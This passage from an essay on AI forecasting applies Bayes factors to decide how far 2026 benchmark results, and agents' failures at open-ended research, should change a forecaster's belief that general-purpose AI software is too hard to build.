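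The factor of ten is the doubtful part of this calculation, because success on benchmarks may be weak evidence of general ability. Companies train their models on tasks that a computer can mark and then test them on more of the same. If so, the results would be nearly as likely even if the software was permanently out of reach. The table shows the revised probability that the software is too hard, for different starting points and different strengths of evidence.

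| How many times likelier the results are if the software is feasible | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 22% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

A sceptic who thought machines would never handle abstract mathematics or unfamiliar puzzles was wrong and should use the top row. A sceptic who expected them to master anything with a clear answer and then get stuck should use one of the lower rows, because 2026 looks much as she expected. Dreyfus predicted a similar pattern in the 1960s, so this second view was not invented to fit the results.

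A forecaster who can't decide between the rows should average the chances they give the results, not the rows' final answers. Suppose the results had a 50% chance of happening if the software is feasible. If it is too hard, they had a 5% chance if benchmarks track general ability and a 33% chance if they don't. If she thinks the two views of benchmarks are equally likely, the results had about a 19% chance if the software is too hard. The ratio is then 50 to 19, or about 2.6, and her probability that the software is too hard falls from 30% to 14%. The evidence is much weaker than it would be if she were sure that benchmarks track general ability, when the ratio would be 10.

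She should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons all rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so if one of them is misleading about general ability, the others probably are too. If she treated them as independent and divided her odds by ten for each, her 30% would fall to 0.04%.

The failures justify a smaller adjustment in the other direction. Agents were bound to fail at open-ended research in 2026 if the software is too hard, but they also had, say, an 80% chance of failing if it is feasible and just unfinished. Their failure therefore multiplies the odds of "too hard" by only 1.25, which would raise a probability of 4% to about 5%.

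Success at that kind of research would be far more informative. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers and with newer models. If experts began to accept the results regularly, even a forecaster who had expected machines to stall at tasks that need judgment would have to treat that as strong evidence. A Bayes factor of ten would lower her 22% to about 3%.
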